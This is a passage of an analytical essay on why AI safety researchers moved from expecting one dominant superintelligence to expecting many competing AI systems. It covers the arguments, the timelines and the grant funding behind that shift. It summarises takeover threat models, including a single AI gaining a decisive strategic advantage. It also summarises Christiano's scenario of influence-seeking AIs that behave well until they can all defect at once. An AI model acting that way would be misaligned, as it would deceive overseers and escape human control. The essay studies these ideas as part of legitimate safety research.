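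Dafoe also wrote that many longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future, came to AI governance from the superintelligence perspective. So some new governance researchers arrived with the older assumption, and a larger share of governance researchers would not necessarily have meant a larger share who expected many systems. This is another reason to be cautious about estimates that treat the whole profession alike.

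The ecology perspective, one of the alternatives to the superintelligence perspective, came at least partly from people already in the debate. Dafoe's examples of it were a book by Robin Hanson and a technical report by Eric Drexler. Of the three perspectives, it is the closest to the many-system framing, because only it imagines a population of advanced AIs. The perspective that Dafoe linked to economists is further away, because it doesn't require the AIs to be especially powerful.

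Dafoe thought that people who expect a superintelligence should still study the economy and politics of the world in which it would appear. He wanted researchers concerned about AI to form a "Metropolis", with close connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, instead of an isolated island. In his 2019 slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, he had already called AI a general purpose technology and discussed "structural" risks, which arise from the situation people are in more than from anyone's malice or carelessness. His example in the later essay was the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, fast-moving warfare and climate change, though it is hard to say whose fault any of these was.

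### Where the idea came from

The agendas' acknowledgements suggest that insiders originated most of the argument about existential risk. Kulveit and colleagues traced part of their argument to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, who warned that evolutionary competition could slowly erode what people value. They also credited Hanson, Christiano, Critch and the blogger Scott Alexander, who in 2016 described an economy of automated companies that keep one another in business without any people. Critch's Production Web is a more detailed version of the same idea, and he cited Alexander's essay along with Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* and earlier work on AI races.

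Acknowledgements are imperfect evidence, because authors tend to cite people their readers will recognise and sometimes find a predecessor only after having the idea themselves. But it would be hard to explain all these citations as politeness, since they are for specific arguments and several of the cited works were public years before the first agenda.

Social scientists had some of the same ideas. Kulveit and colleagues cited a 2015 article by Dafoe on how competition limits people's choices about technology. They also cited 2018 work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered whether AIs could multiply and compete with people until people could no longer afford basic necessities. Dafoe's account of competition closely resembles the one in Critch's story, in which companies that refuse to automate fall behind. Someone entering alignment research from social science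 could therefore have supplied part of the argument, or reached it separately. Critch's post suggests that ideas from social science sometimes reached alignment researchers late, since he mentioned that he had only recently learned of the "field", a concept sociologists use to explain people's behaviour by the structure around them.

Multi-agent researchers had studied groups of programs for even longer, since at least the 1970s. They mostly wanted the programs to trade, search or play games well, and had no particular interest in human extinction. Dafoe and colleagues described ARCHES as coming from "the AI safety community", which suggests that they saw their own project as separate. If the alignment field later came to count their work as its own, then the definition of alignment research changed, in addition to people moving between fields.

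The order of publication is only a limited guide to who influenced whom. Clifton's agenda appeared a year before *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, but Dafoe and colleagues had written a first draft of theirs by August 2019, four months before Clifton's came out. The two groups may have influenced each other. In May 2019, the Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop near San Francisco for 21 researchers, some of them from DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute. Dafoe and his seven co-authors all worked at one of those two organizations, though that doesn't mean any of them attended.

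The three early agendas also had different motives. In a later post about its work on multi-agent systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk cited the other two as examples of research that didn't depend on its concern about extreme suffering. People with different backgrounds and aims turned to the same subject within about a year and a half. Newcomers can't fully explain this, because Critch was already in the field and the centre had begun its work on bargaining before it published Clifton's agenda. Something else, such as a shared argument or the visible progress of several AI companies, may have made the subject seem more urgent to all of them.

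### What newcomers added

Newcomers have a stronger claim to the methods. Dafoe and colleagues compared the kinds of multi-agent research that different disciplines cited, using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers by whether the agents' interests were shared, completely opposed or mixed. Papers on completely opposed interests received about 10% to 15% of the multi-agent citations from machine learning and reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error), compared with 2% from economics and 4% from other multi-agent research.

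The keywords were a rough guide, but the result fits machine learning's most famous successes, in chess, Go and poker. Machine-learning researchers knew how to train agents against one another, but had spent a lot of their effort on games that leave no room for cooperation. Such games are rare. There are 144 distinct games in which two players each have two choices and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, and in the great majority the players have some interests in common. Economists and other social scientists had spent decades studying situations where interests partly overlap and partly conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* proposed to combine their theories with the new techniques for training agents, and its team of newcomers from both fields was well placed to do so.

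Those techniques let researchers test problems that earlier writers could only describe. In one experiment by Hammond and colleagues, two language models had to drive cars out of the way of an emergency vehicle. One had been trained to pull over to the right, as in America, and the other to the left, as in India. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment shows that agents with the same goal can fail together even when each drives correctly by its own rules. But the researchers deliberately gave the models incompatible habits, so the results are a poor guide to how often this would happen on real roads. They also expected more capable AIs to get better at avoiding such mix-ups.

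Insiders also worked on game theory. Critch's interests included open-source game theory, which studies what programs do when they can read each other's code. Caspar Oesterheld began developing the idea of safe Pareto improvements at the Foundational Research Institute, one of the organisations that became the Center on Long-Term Risk. These are ways for people to instruct the AIs that bargain for them so that every side does at least as well as before. Oesterheld later worked the idea out at Duke University with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, and they presented it at the 2020 workshop for which Dafoe and colleagues had written their agenda. The idea came from inside the community, and academia helped to develop it and find it an audience.

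Newcomers probably did most to make the subject respectable. A paper by seven DeepMind researchers and an Oxford political scientist, written for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, could reach people who would not have read a LessWrong post about astronomical suffering. Dafoe and colleagues also preferred "Cooperative AI" to a name like "multi-agent AI" because it describes the research's goal. By 2025, the multi-agent risk report had seven Google DeepMind employees among its authors, and its advisers included professors at Harvard, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon.

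Some insiders had wanted this kind of standing. In its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, the Center on Long-Term Risk considered founding a university institute, partly because it would carry more prestige than an independent organisation. Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from effects other than its written findings, such as training people and giving thoughtful experts more authority.

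A research topic can attract new people by becoming respectable without persuading established researchers. The Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new research for people in the field, gave Clifton's agenda a friendly but qualified review. The reviewer thought the agenda made sense for someone who cares far more about preventing extreme suffering than about anything else, but expected other technical safety research to do more good by most other standards. This is only one reader's opinion, but it suggests that making many-system research available wasn't enough to make researchers already in the field switch to it.

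### People who came because of the framing

Once many-system research had a name and a list of open problems, it could attract people who already had the right skills. Their arrival would be a result of the change as well as a cause. In late 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk planned to build a field around bargaining between learning AIs and to recruit from both machine learning and the effective altruism community. It also considered starting a separate laboratory for multi-agent safety, because a machine learning laboratory might attract different people, and perhaps more.

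That year the centre received 67 applications for its first summer research fellowship and made eleven offers. The programme led directly to at least four hires and two grants. The applicants had chosen an organisation whose main research priority was conflict between AIs, and the centre then chose among them, so the people it hired may well have been unusually interested in multi-agent problems.

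An outside researcher could also take up the subject without changing jobs. Adrian Hutter, who worked at Google in Zurich, wrote a paper on how learning agents behave when they can see each other's strategies, after conversations at one of the centre's workshops in 2019. A survey of the field might count him as a machine-learning researcher who brought a many-agent approach with him, even though an alignment organisation had helped inspire the paper.

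Dafoe's three perspectives give another reason to expect this kind of selection. Someone who thinks a superintelligence will soon emerge from one laboratory has good reason to focus on that laboratory and on technical safety. Someone who expects AI to change society through many companies and countries needs to know about trade, war and law, and will want to hire people who understand them. A research director who comes to hold the second view will then recruit more economists and political scientists. Their views will shift the field's average, even though the director's change of mind came first.

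Selection doesn't explain every newcomer. Dafoe had studied competition between states before the agendas existed, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* was written mostly by people who already worked on multi-agent problems, so they could bring the framing with them. The 2025 report is harder to classify, since some of its 44 authors could have joined because of the earlier agendas. The most direct way to find out would be to ask all 44 what they were working on before they took an interest in AI safety, and what persuaded them to get involved.

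## The order of arguments and technical events

An argument or event can only have changed people's minds if it came first, so we can use dates to check the claim that reasons moved the field towards the many-system framing. By January 2019 the change was visible enough for Ngo and Dai to discuss its causes, and by that August Dafoe and colleagues had a draft of their agenda for cooperative AI. Anything later may have helped the framing spread, but can't have started it.

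### Why a sudden jump would leave one system in charge

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) set out the case for expecting a single winner. In his scenario, one project's AI goes from human level to far beyond it before any rival can follow. The lead gives that project, or the AI itself, a decisive strategic advantage. Whoever holds the advantage then uses it to suppress competitors and form a singleton.

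The first step depends on whether the transition takes less time than the second project needs to catch up. Bostrom looked at six races between the superpowers, including those for the atomic bomb, the first satellite and the first person in space. The runner-up was behind by roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. If AI's transition took two weeks, any of these leads would let the leader finish before its rival started. If it took a year, only three of the six would be long enough, and if it took ten years, none would. Bostrom therefore thought that several projects would very probably go through a slow transition at the same time, and that a medium-speed transition could involve either one project or several.

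A power with a large lead doesn't automatically take over the world either. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and didn't do so, though Bertrand Russell and others proposed attacking the Soviet Union or threatening to. In 1946 the United States offered to hand its monopoly to an international agency, but Stalin refused. Bostrom expected a superintelligent AI to show less restraint, because it would have no internal factions to fear and, with a big enough lead, might be able to disarm its rivals with little loss.

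The first step fails if progress is gradual. If each AI is only a little better than the last and several projects are at work, the best AI will have rivals that are nearly as good. People could still lose control, however. When Adamczewski's essay appeared on LessWrong, one reader explained that a single AI can take over only if it is far ahead of the second best, whereas AIs in general could displace human values if they are far ahead of people.

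"Gradual" is ambiguous, though. *Continuity Assumptions* distinguishes a true step from a cliff, which is continuous but so steep that it looks like a step from far away. Bostrom's illustration is a cliff. A system has been doubling in capability every 18 months when it starts to contribute as much to its own improvement as everyone else does. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months the system is a thousand times as capable. The curve is continuous, but a project a year behind would be hopelessly outclassed.

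Bostrom also showed how a leader could win a race that looked close. Suppose the transition takes a year, with nine months of slow progress followed by three of very fast progress, and the second project is six months behind. Both projects are in transition at the same time for half a year, but the leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival gets to the fast part.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, started from Christiano's remark that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo argued that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world, since the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of about four months to three years would be enough.

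A project could build up such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret and using everyone else's. Suppose one laboratory makes 10 discoveries a year and publishes none, while nine rivals make 9 each and publish them all. After a year, the secretive laboratory can use 91 discoveries and each rival can use 81, even though the rivals together made about eight times as many as it did.

Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to dominate even if progress was gradual. The arithmetic behind this estimate is a little generous. In Kokotajlo's main scenario, the leader is six months ahead midway through, which the post equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At the stated speeds, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, which reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as in the industrial era. Kokotajlo later reported an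 important flaw in one of the key arguments and offered an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The 30% estimate therefore deserves little weight, but secrecy can clearly widen a lead however smooth progress is.

A world with many powerful AIs could also unite later, and Bostrom considered several ways this might happen, including a treaty. So gradual progress makes many systems likely, at least for a time, but doesn't guarantee them.

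### Objections from 2007 to 2019

People had questioned the idea of a single winner well before Bostrom's book. At Stanford in October 2007, with Yudkowsky in the audience, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro was asked about malicious AIs. He favoured a large "ecology" of AIs and people living under a shared constitution. He said AIs would have to police one another because people would be too slow. A participant in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book run by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, transcribed Omohundro's answer.

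The best-known challenge came a year later, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on the blog they then shared about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly and whether it might then take over the world. According to *Superintelligence 6*, another session of Grace's reading group, they also debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself would use each improvement to find the next, while Hanson thought that innovation comes from many places at once. In a 2014 restatement quoted in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), Hanson argued that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks using many separate modules. In his view, there is no one place to improve it, so no project could improve vastly faster than the rest of the world.

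Bostrom gave the alternative a chapter, mostly about economics, that fills 26 of the book's roughly 260 pages. When machines can do every job more cheaply, wages fall below what a person needs to live on, and people survive on savings, property or welfare. The chapter compares workers with horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s, though horses, unlike people, could not own shares. Since software is easy to copy, the population of digital workers could grow until each earned only enough to keep running. In the acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Hanson, Christiano, Grace and Eric Drexler for discussions that helped to clarify his thinking, so the people who did most to challenge the single-winner argument were talking to him before he published it.

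Christiano had already made his position clear in Grace's reading group in October 2014. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without rapid changes. Another participant had quoted a rough calculation that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Christiano noted that even this increase would give the team only a modest share of world output, and he thought other people were more likely to seize a rich AI company's assets than the company was to seize theirs.

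Four years later, Christiano (2018) made the case at length in *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that people usually build a slightly worse version of something before they build the real thing. A slightly worse AI would make the economy grow almost as fast and armies almost as strong, so the first AI to match people at everything would arrive in a world that weaker AIs had already transformed. Believers in a sudden jump replied that human brains aren't very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build rockets. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers try to make every model as useful as they can.

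Christiano's *What failure looks like* followed in March 2019 and was the source of two scenarios in the 2020 survey. In one, people who train AIs to reduce reported crimes, for example, may get fewer reports without less crime, and gradually lose the ability to notice or correct this. In the other, AIs that have learned to seek influence may behave well while this helps them gain influence, then all stop doing so at once during a crisis. Neither scenario requires one AI to be far ahead of the others.

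Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, had appeared two months earlier. Drexler accepted that AI would speed up AI research, but denied that this required an agent that rewrites itself, because designing, training and testing models are separate tasks that companies can automate one at a time. He thought the likely result was a growing range of specialised services that together could do anything a superintelligence could. Companies have since built general-purpose agents as well, which counts against some of his forecast, but AI has improved through whole companies using many tools, much as he expected.

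Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, from May 2019, is the best contemporary record of the shift. He credited Christiano and Grace with the version of the argument that dropped the sudden jump but kept alignment as the source of the danger. He also found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's, and that it was often unclear which argument motivated a given person. He was writing while the change was happening, so he could not have simplified the account in hindsight. It records what people argued in public, but doesn't measure how many of them were persuaded.

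One reader of *Takeoff speeds* reported moving towards gradual progress, partly because of its point about chimpanzees. Another had expected a better argument from Christiano and moved the other way. A third wrote later that the essay had changed many people's opinions significantly. These are only scattered comments, but in them the argument came before the change of mind, as the "changed minds" explanation requires.

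### What people could observe

Most of these arguments relied on economics, history and evolution. Hardly any depended on facts about AI that were unknown in 2008. New evidence about AI is a separate possible cause, with its own timeline.

| Development | Date | Early enough to have started the change? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding as a rival to DeepMind | December 2015 | Yes |
| DeepMind's Go programs beat the best human players | 2016–2017 | Yes, but the evidence pointed both ways |
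| OpenAI reports that computing power in the largest training runs doubles every three to four months | May 2018 | Yes |
| Language models improve steadily as they get bigger | 2019–2020 | Mostly too late |
| Several companies sell comparable chatbots | From 2023 | No |
| Freely downloadable models are months behind the best ones | From about 2024 | No |
| Companies deploy agents in large numbers | 2025–2026 | No |

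OpenAI's founding gave people the strongest reason to reconsider the picture of a single secret project. From the end of 2015 two well-funded laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind, were openly trying to build general AI, and Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu also had large research groups. But the two laboratories were not wholly independent of the argument for a single winner. Bostrom's acknowledgements also include Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who helped to found DeepMind. People who took the idea of a single winner seriously had a motive to start a competitor, and starting one made a single winner less likely.

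The gains from scaling came too late to have started the shift, though they could have influenced the 2020 survey in which 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for Bostrom's scenario. OpenAI's study of how language models improve with size came out in January 2020, a year after Ngo and Dai's exchange, and GPT-3 followed a few months later. Scaling has mixed implications for the number of systems. If progress comes from published methods and a lot of hardware, any rival that can afford the hardware can copy it. That suggests a handful of leading developers, though one of them might be able to outspend the rest.

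The evidence since then has been much clearer. By late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models near the front, and the best downloadable models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind. Public rankings leave out unreleased models, so the real leads may be longer, and Kokotajlo's argument depends on companies holding models back in this way. A gap of a few months is also well within the range of the historical races Bostrom cites. One developer could still win if the final transition takes weeks, even with three or four close together now.

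Nobody has yet seen that transition. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. World output has been growing at roughly 3%, which doubles it in a little under 24 years. By this definition, the takeoff hasn't started, so the close match between companies is evidence about conditions before a takeoff more than about what happens during one.

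Some newer evidence concerns the speed of self-improvement. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* notes that Yudkowsky's classic theory assumed doublings within seconds or hours, because it expected an AI to think at about the speed of a computer chip, billions of steps per second. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens (short pieces of text) per second. The essay also discusses how a leader would turn intelligence into control before its rivals caught up. Sabotaging their computers might be quick enough, but elections take years, and earning enough money to buy up the market probably would too. These are good reasons to expect several systems, but they depend on what AI looked like in 2026.

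The new evidence still hasn't convinced everyone. The same essay points out that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, ends either with one American AI in control or with that AI and a Chinese one dividing the world between them.

### Why the objections took ten years to spread

The strongest point in favour of a social explanation is how long the field took to accept an argument it already had. Omohundro described a society of AIs in 2007, and Hanson argued against the assumption of a single winner in 2008. Brundage could still report Hanson's objection as a sceptic's view in 2015, but by 2019 many alignment researchers shared its conclusion. In the meantime, the field's membership had changed a great deal and the central argument had barely changed.

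The usual reply is that deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data, made the old objections more credible. In 2008 nobody knew how a powerful AI would be built. Even in 2014, Bostrom thought a small team might build one from a few basic principles, and he didn't rule out a lone hacker doing so. As the best results came to depend on expensive hardware and published methods, a secret breakthrough by a small group became harder to imagine. On this account, people were right to be unsure about Hanson's argument in 2008 and to take it more seriously ten years later.

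The reply is reasonable, but deep learning didn't support Hanson on every point. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned Go from only the rules and within days surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of the debate, since a fairly simple, general design had quickly surpassed human knowledge of the game. Hanson had expected progress to require many separate modules. Someone following the technical news closely could have become more worried about a sudden jump.

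Hanson and Christiano also drew different conclusions from gradual progress. Hanson used it to argue that the danger was smaller than Yudkowsky thought and early alignment work less urgent. Christiano considered Hanson a typical believer in slow takeoff, but disagreed with many of his more detailed claims and thought they distracted from the strongest argument. Christiano himself argued that AI would transform the world sooner than people expected, and that alignment would still matter. One reader admitted that they had previously taken "slow takeoff" as a reason to relax.

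Part of the delay therefore came from the lack of a detailed argument for gradual but dangerous progress, which the field didn't have until about 2018. Social factors also mattered, because alignment researchers could accept Christiano's version without giving up their jobs or their sense of purpose, and he had worked on the problem for years. The same argument from an outsider might have persuaded fewer of them, though this can't be tested.

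The main participants in the 2008 debate had access to the same news as everyone else, but it did not lead them to agree. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano were still disputing the claims in *Takeoff speeds*. If evidence alone had settled the matter, we would expect two such well-informed people to have moved closer to agreement. The evidence probably shifted people who were undecided, and newcomers were more likely than founders to be undecided.

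### Did the conclusion outlive its reasons?

A less charitable explanation is motivated reasoning. Alignment researchers used to say that AI was dangerous because one system would suddenly pull ahead. When that looked less likely, many of them said that AI was dangerous because many systems would compete. Critics ask why anyone needed the second argument if the first was sound. On this view, the many-system framing caught on because it let researchers keep a conclusion they had staked their careers on.

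Part of the reply is that a new argument doesn't imply that the old one failed. Many people making the newer arguments had never relied on the older ones. And according to a reader of Adamczewski's essay, many people motivated by the argument from a sudden jump had always thought the jump less than 50% likely, but still worth preparing for.

Suppose that a researcher gives a sudden jump a 50% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it happens and 10% if progress is gradual. The total risk is 20%. If the researcher later cuts the chance of a jump to 10% and changes nothing else, the total falls to 12%. That may still justify a career in alignment, so staying in the field is no sign of bias. But if the researcher still puts the total at 20%, their estimate of the risk from gradual progress must have risen from 10% to about 19%, and they should be able to say why.

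By that standard the record is mixed. Adamczewski thought the newer risks unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale, so people who switched to them had in effect weakened their conclusion, as we would expect if they were updating honestly. More awkwardly, the newer arguments received less detailed treatment than the ones they replaced. One reader who reviewed the essay said their main motivation was that AI will have a huge impact and that it is worth trying to make that impact good. This is sensible, but so broad that no discovery about takeoff could overturn it.

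Motivated reasoning could explain why researchers wanted another argument, but it explains less well why they chose this one. If they only needed a reason to keep worrying about AI, they could have pointed to the danger of terrorists or a dictator using obedient AI, which doesn't require a world with many powerful AIs.

### Social causes and true beliefs

Even if all the social explanations are right, and people came to expect many systems because of who hired them, whom they admired and what they needed to believe, they could still be right. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge a belief false because of where it came from. A student who believes in evolution only because a teacher said so has a poor reason for a true belief. Similarly, people's reasons for expecting many systems don't affect how many companies can train a leading model.

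If Critch is right about the habit of silence and the loyalty to MIRI, the older view that one AI would dominate has social causes too. In that case, social origins alone are no reason to reject either that view or the newer one that there will be several powerful AIs.

How researchers came to agree affects how much weight other people should give to their agreement. If a hundred researchers conclude that there will be many systems, their agreement is good evidence if each studied the question, but little stronger than one person's opinion if they all picked up the idea from the same admired colleague. Selection also weakens the evidence, because people who find the first arguments for AI risk unconvincing tend to stop reading, so those who have read everything mostly agree, whether or not the arguments are good. Someone deciding whether to expect one powerful AI or many would do better to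 look at how far ahead of their rivals developers are, how long it takes to train a successor and how fast secrets leak.

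## Grant records

A funder could shift a field's framing by paying established researchers to change topic. Those researchers would publish on single AI systems before the grant and on many systems after it, and some would return to their old subject when the money ran out. A funder could also bring in new people through scholarships and new laboratories. These people would receive their first payment before producing their first work on AI risk.

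A funder could also keep some research groups open while others close, which would show more in organisations' accounts than in publication lists. Or a funder could reward certain language, so that applicants start to mention groups of AIs in their proposals without changing their methods.

In all four cases, the money, or at least the hope of it, has to come before the change. Funders usually publish the dates and amounts of their grants, so this is easier to check than the influence of an argument.

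### The money behind cooperative AI

The best-documented case is the Cooperative AI Foundation. Its funder is a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. According to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, the nonprofit began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in 2022. In May 2021 the foundation announced a $15 million commitment from the nonprofit. The foundation then made its first major grant, $500,000 for a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University under Vincent Conitzer. Macroscopic gave the laboratory another $3 million. Macroscopic was also the foundation's initial backer, so all $3.5 million probably came from one source.

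This money came too late to have inspired *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which appeared five months before the public commitment. Funders often discuss a large commitment for months before they announce it, so the last stages of writing may have overlapped with those talks. The first draft is much less likely to have overlapped with them, since it existed by August 2019, 21 months before the announcement.

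The authors do not appear to have had earlier grants for the work either. They thanked no grantmaker in their acknowledgements, and none of the eight is named as a recipient on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* page, which lists 46 grants the fund has made since 2018. Seven of them worked at DeepMind, and their salaries there probably supported the paper more than any charity did.

The Center on Long-Term Risk itself had earlier support. In December 2020 it reported that some of its staff were advising Macroscopic, which had promised to pay roughly its "fair share" of the centre's costs. The promise was small at that point, increasing the time the centre could run on its reserves from about 6.5 months to 7.3. The centre's reports differ on when the advising began; one suggests 2019 and the next suggests 2021, perhaps because staff gave general advice before they started to recommend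 particular grants.

The centre's fund had also made small grants of its own from December 2019. It spent about $212,000 on multi-agent topics, excluding decision theory, before the $15 million commitment. Most of this paid for two graduate students, Johannes Treutlein and Anthony DiGiovanni, to study multi-agent reinforcement learning. Treutlein had worked at the centre and chose the subject because of a section in its research agenda, so in his case the idea clearly came before the money that let him act on it.

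### The funder and the researchers knew each other

Macroscopic's interest in conflict between AIs came from the same circle of people as the research. Ruairi Donnelly, one of its founders, chaired the board of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2021, and an early page of the Cooperative AI Foundation lists him as a prospective trustee alongside Allan Dafoe. The centre's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* reports that Macroscopic made the $15 million commitment and the $3 million grant partly on the centre's recommendation. It adds that the centre usually looked into opportunities it had heard about through people it already knew. Three of the centre's staff helped to set up the foundation. Lewis Hammond, a summer fellow at the centre in 2021, joined them and later became lead author of the 2025 report on multi-agent risks.

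The overlap has lasted. Jesse Clifton, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2019 agenda, is a trustee of both that centre and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which also lists Clifton as a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* has eight authors, five of whom are now trustees or advisers of the foundation.

The centre was working on bargaining between AIs before Macroscopic existed. People who already cared about the subject gained access to a lot of money and spent some of it on that work. It would therefore be misleading to say that a rich outsider steered researchers towards a topic they would otherwise have ignored.

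Part of the money was a windfall. ABI's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says that Donnelly, an early employee of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, exchanged $562,000 of salary for FTX tokens at 5 cents each. At his request, FTX sent the tokens, about 11.2 million, to his charity. Public trading opened at $1, and the charity made millions by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020. Mintz's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices* includes a reply from Donnelly's lawyer, who said that the tokens were unpaid wages and had not belonged to FTX, and that nobody had accused Donnelly of misconduct.

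The windfall helps to separate the effect of money from the effect of argument, because token prices rose for reasons unrelated to the merits of studying many AIs. But the prices could affect only how much Macroscopic could spend. Its choice of cooperative AI still depended on what its founders and advisers believed.

### What the grants changed

By December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed twelve research grants worth about $3.1 million in total, roughly a fifth of Macroscopic's commitment. Most went to professors at universities such as Harvard, Stanford and Oxford. A few of the projects don't depend on there being several AIs. Ariel Procaccia of Harvard, for example, received $233,264 to study how an AI could serve a group of people who want different things, which would be just as useful to someone building a singleton.

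Conitzer's laboratory is the best evidence that money enlarged the field. It accounts for 8 of the 11 full-time equivalents that McAleese counted at organisations specialising in multi-agent alignment. If Macroscopic's $3 million covered the same four years as the foundation's $500,000, the laboratory received $875,000 a year from the two, or about $109,000 per full-time equivalent. That could pay for most of a laboratory made up of students and recent graduates.

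The grants didn't make Conitzer change topic, though. He and Caspar Oesterheld had already presented work on how AIs could bargain on people's behalf. Some of his students would presumably have studied similar questions at Duke University, where he taught before. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*, Conitzer said independent AI systems did not yet interact in many situations, but he expected a lot more. His funders were paying for research based on his forecast, several years before companies deployed agents in large numbers.

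The centre's fund came a little closer to redirecting a researcher in October 2021, when it gave $251,060 to support Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan. Wellman was to extend his methods for analysing games to help researchers design and test AIs that bargain. The fund's managers disagreed about the project's merits but hoped it would interest other multi-agent researchers in bargaining. Wellman already worked on strategic interaction, so at most the grant moved him from one multi-agent problem to another. The foundation later awarded him and a colleague $347,424 to measure how well AI agents cooperate, which makes it hard to tell whether he would have kept to the subject without funding.

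The effect of the money is easier to see for people at the start of their careers. The centre's fund paid Nisan Stiennon $81,000 to spend a year studying what it means for two agents to cooperate, so that he wouldn't have to take a job in industry. It paid DiGiovanni's tuition and living costs so that he could do research instead of teaching an introductory class, a change he estimated would free about 15 hours a week. The foundation also spent $134,175 on a contest that attracted 117 teams, although most may have moved on to something else afterwards.

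*A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (Tilli and Eddington, 2025) describes other newcomers whom the foundation supported through existing training programmes. One of them developed a way to measure how much power an AI agent has, a question that could equally be about a single AI. A grant from a cooperative AI foundation therefore does not prove that the recipient assumes many systems.

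Between 2021 and 2022 the fund gave Samuel Martin about $78,000 to connect multi-agent safety research to particular ways the world might end. The fund's managers cited the agendas by Clifton, by Critch and Krueger, and by Dafoe and colleagues, and thought it was still quite uncertain which failures they were meant to prevent. So funders paid for research on many systems before anyone had fully worked out why it mattered, but only after other people had proposed it.

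### Which groups survived

Money clearly helped decide whether the Center on Long-Term Risk could continue. *CLR's Annual Report 2021* put Macroscopic's grants to the centre at around $1.24 million, about two thirds of its planned budget for 2021. At the end of the year the centre had net assets of 2.07 million Swiss francs, enough to run for almost nine months. But this included about 1.2 million francs that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker concerned with existential risk, had yet to pay, and 270,000 from Macroscopic. Without those sums, the centre had enough for about two and a half months.

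About a year later, the Center on Long-Term Risk had to cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and staff volunteered for pay cuts. This partly tests whether the topic shrinks when its funding stops. The centre survived, and its fund continued to support research on bargaining between AIs in 2023 and 2024. But the shortfall was temporary and the Cooperative AI Foundation still had its own money, so this is weak evidence of what would have happened if all the funding had disappeared.

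MIRI is the obvious case to check, and its closure as a technical organisation in 2024 doesn't fit well with the idea that funders changed the field's average by letting single-system groups close. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that MIRI moved away from its mathematical research because it had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in time. MIRI had also received a large grant from Open Philanthropy in February 2019, when the field was already changing.

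### The larger funders

Most of the well-known funders in this field never sorted their grants by the number of AI systems involved. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published its MIRI grant in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* and also funded a class of AI fellows that year. The only figure available for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants comes from Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Later programmes include the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which four AI companies and several philanthropists started in 2023, and a call for research on groups of agents, which the Cooperative AI Foundation announced in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. ARIA is a British government agency that funds ambitious research.

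| Funder and programme | Amount | Share for many-system work |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 grants | $7 million for 37 projects | Unknown |
| Open Philanthropy to MIRI, 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | Probably small, as MIRI mostly studied single AIs |
| Open Philanthropy's 2019 AI fellows | $2.3 million | Unknown |
| Macroscopic to the Cooperative AI Foundation, 2021 | $15 million | Most |
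| Macroscopic to Conitzer's laboratory, 2021 | $3 million | All or nearly all |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund to the Center on Long-Term Risk, due at the end of 2021 | About $1.3 million | Perhaps most, as conflict between AIs was the centre's main subject |
| AI Safety Fund, from 2023 | Over $10 million | Unknown |
| The foundation's call with ARIA and others, 2026 | Up to $10 million | All |

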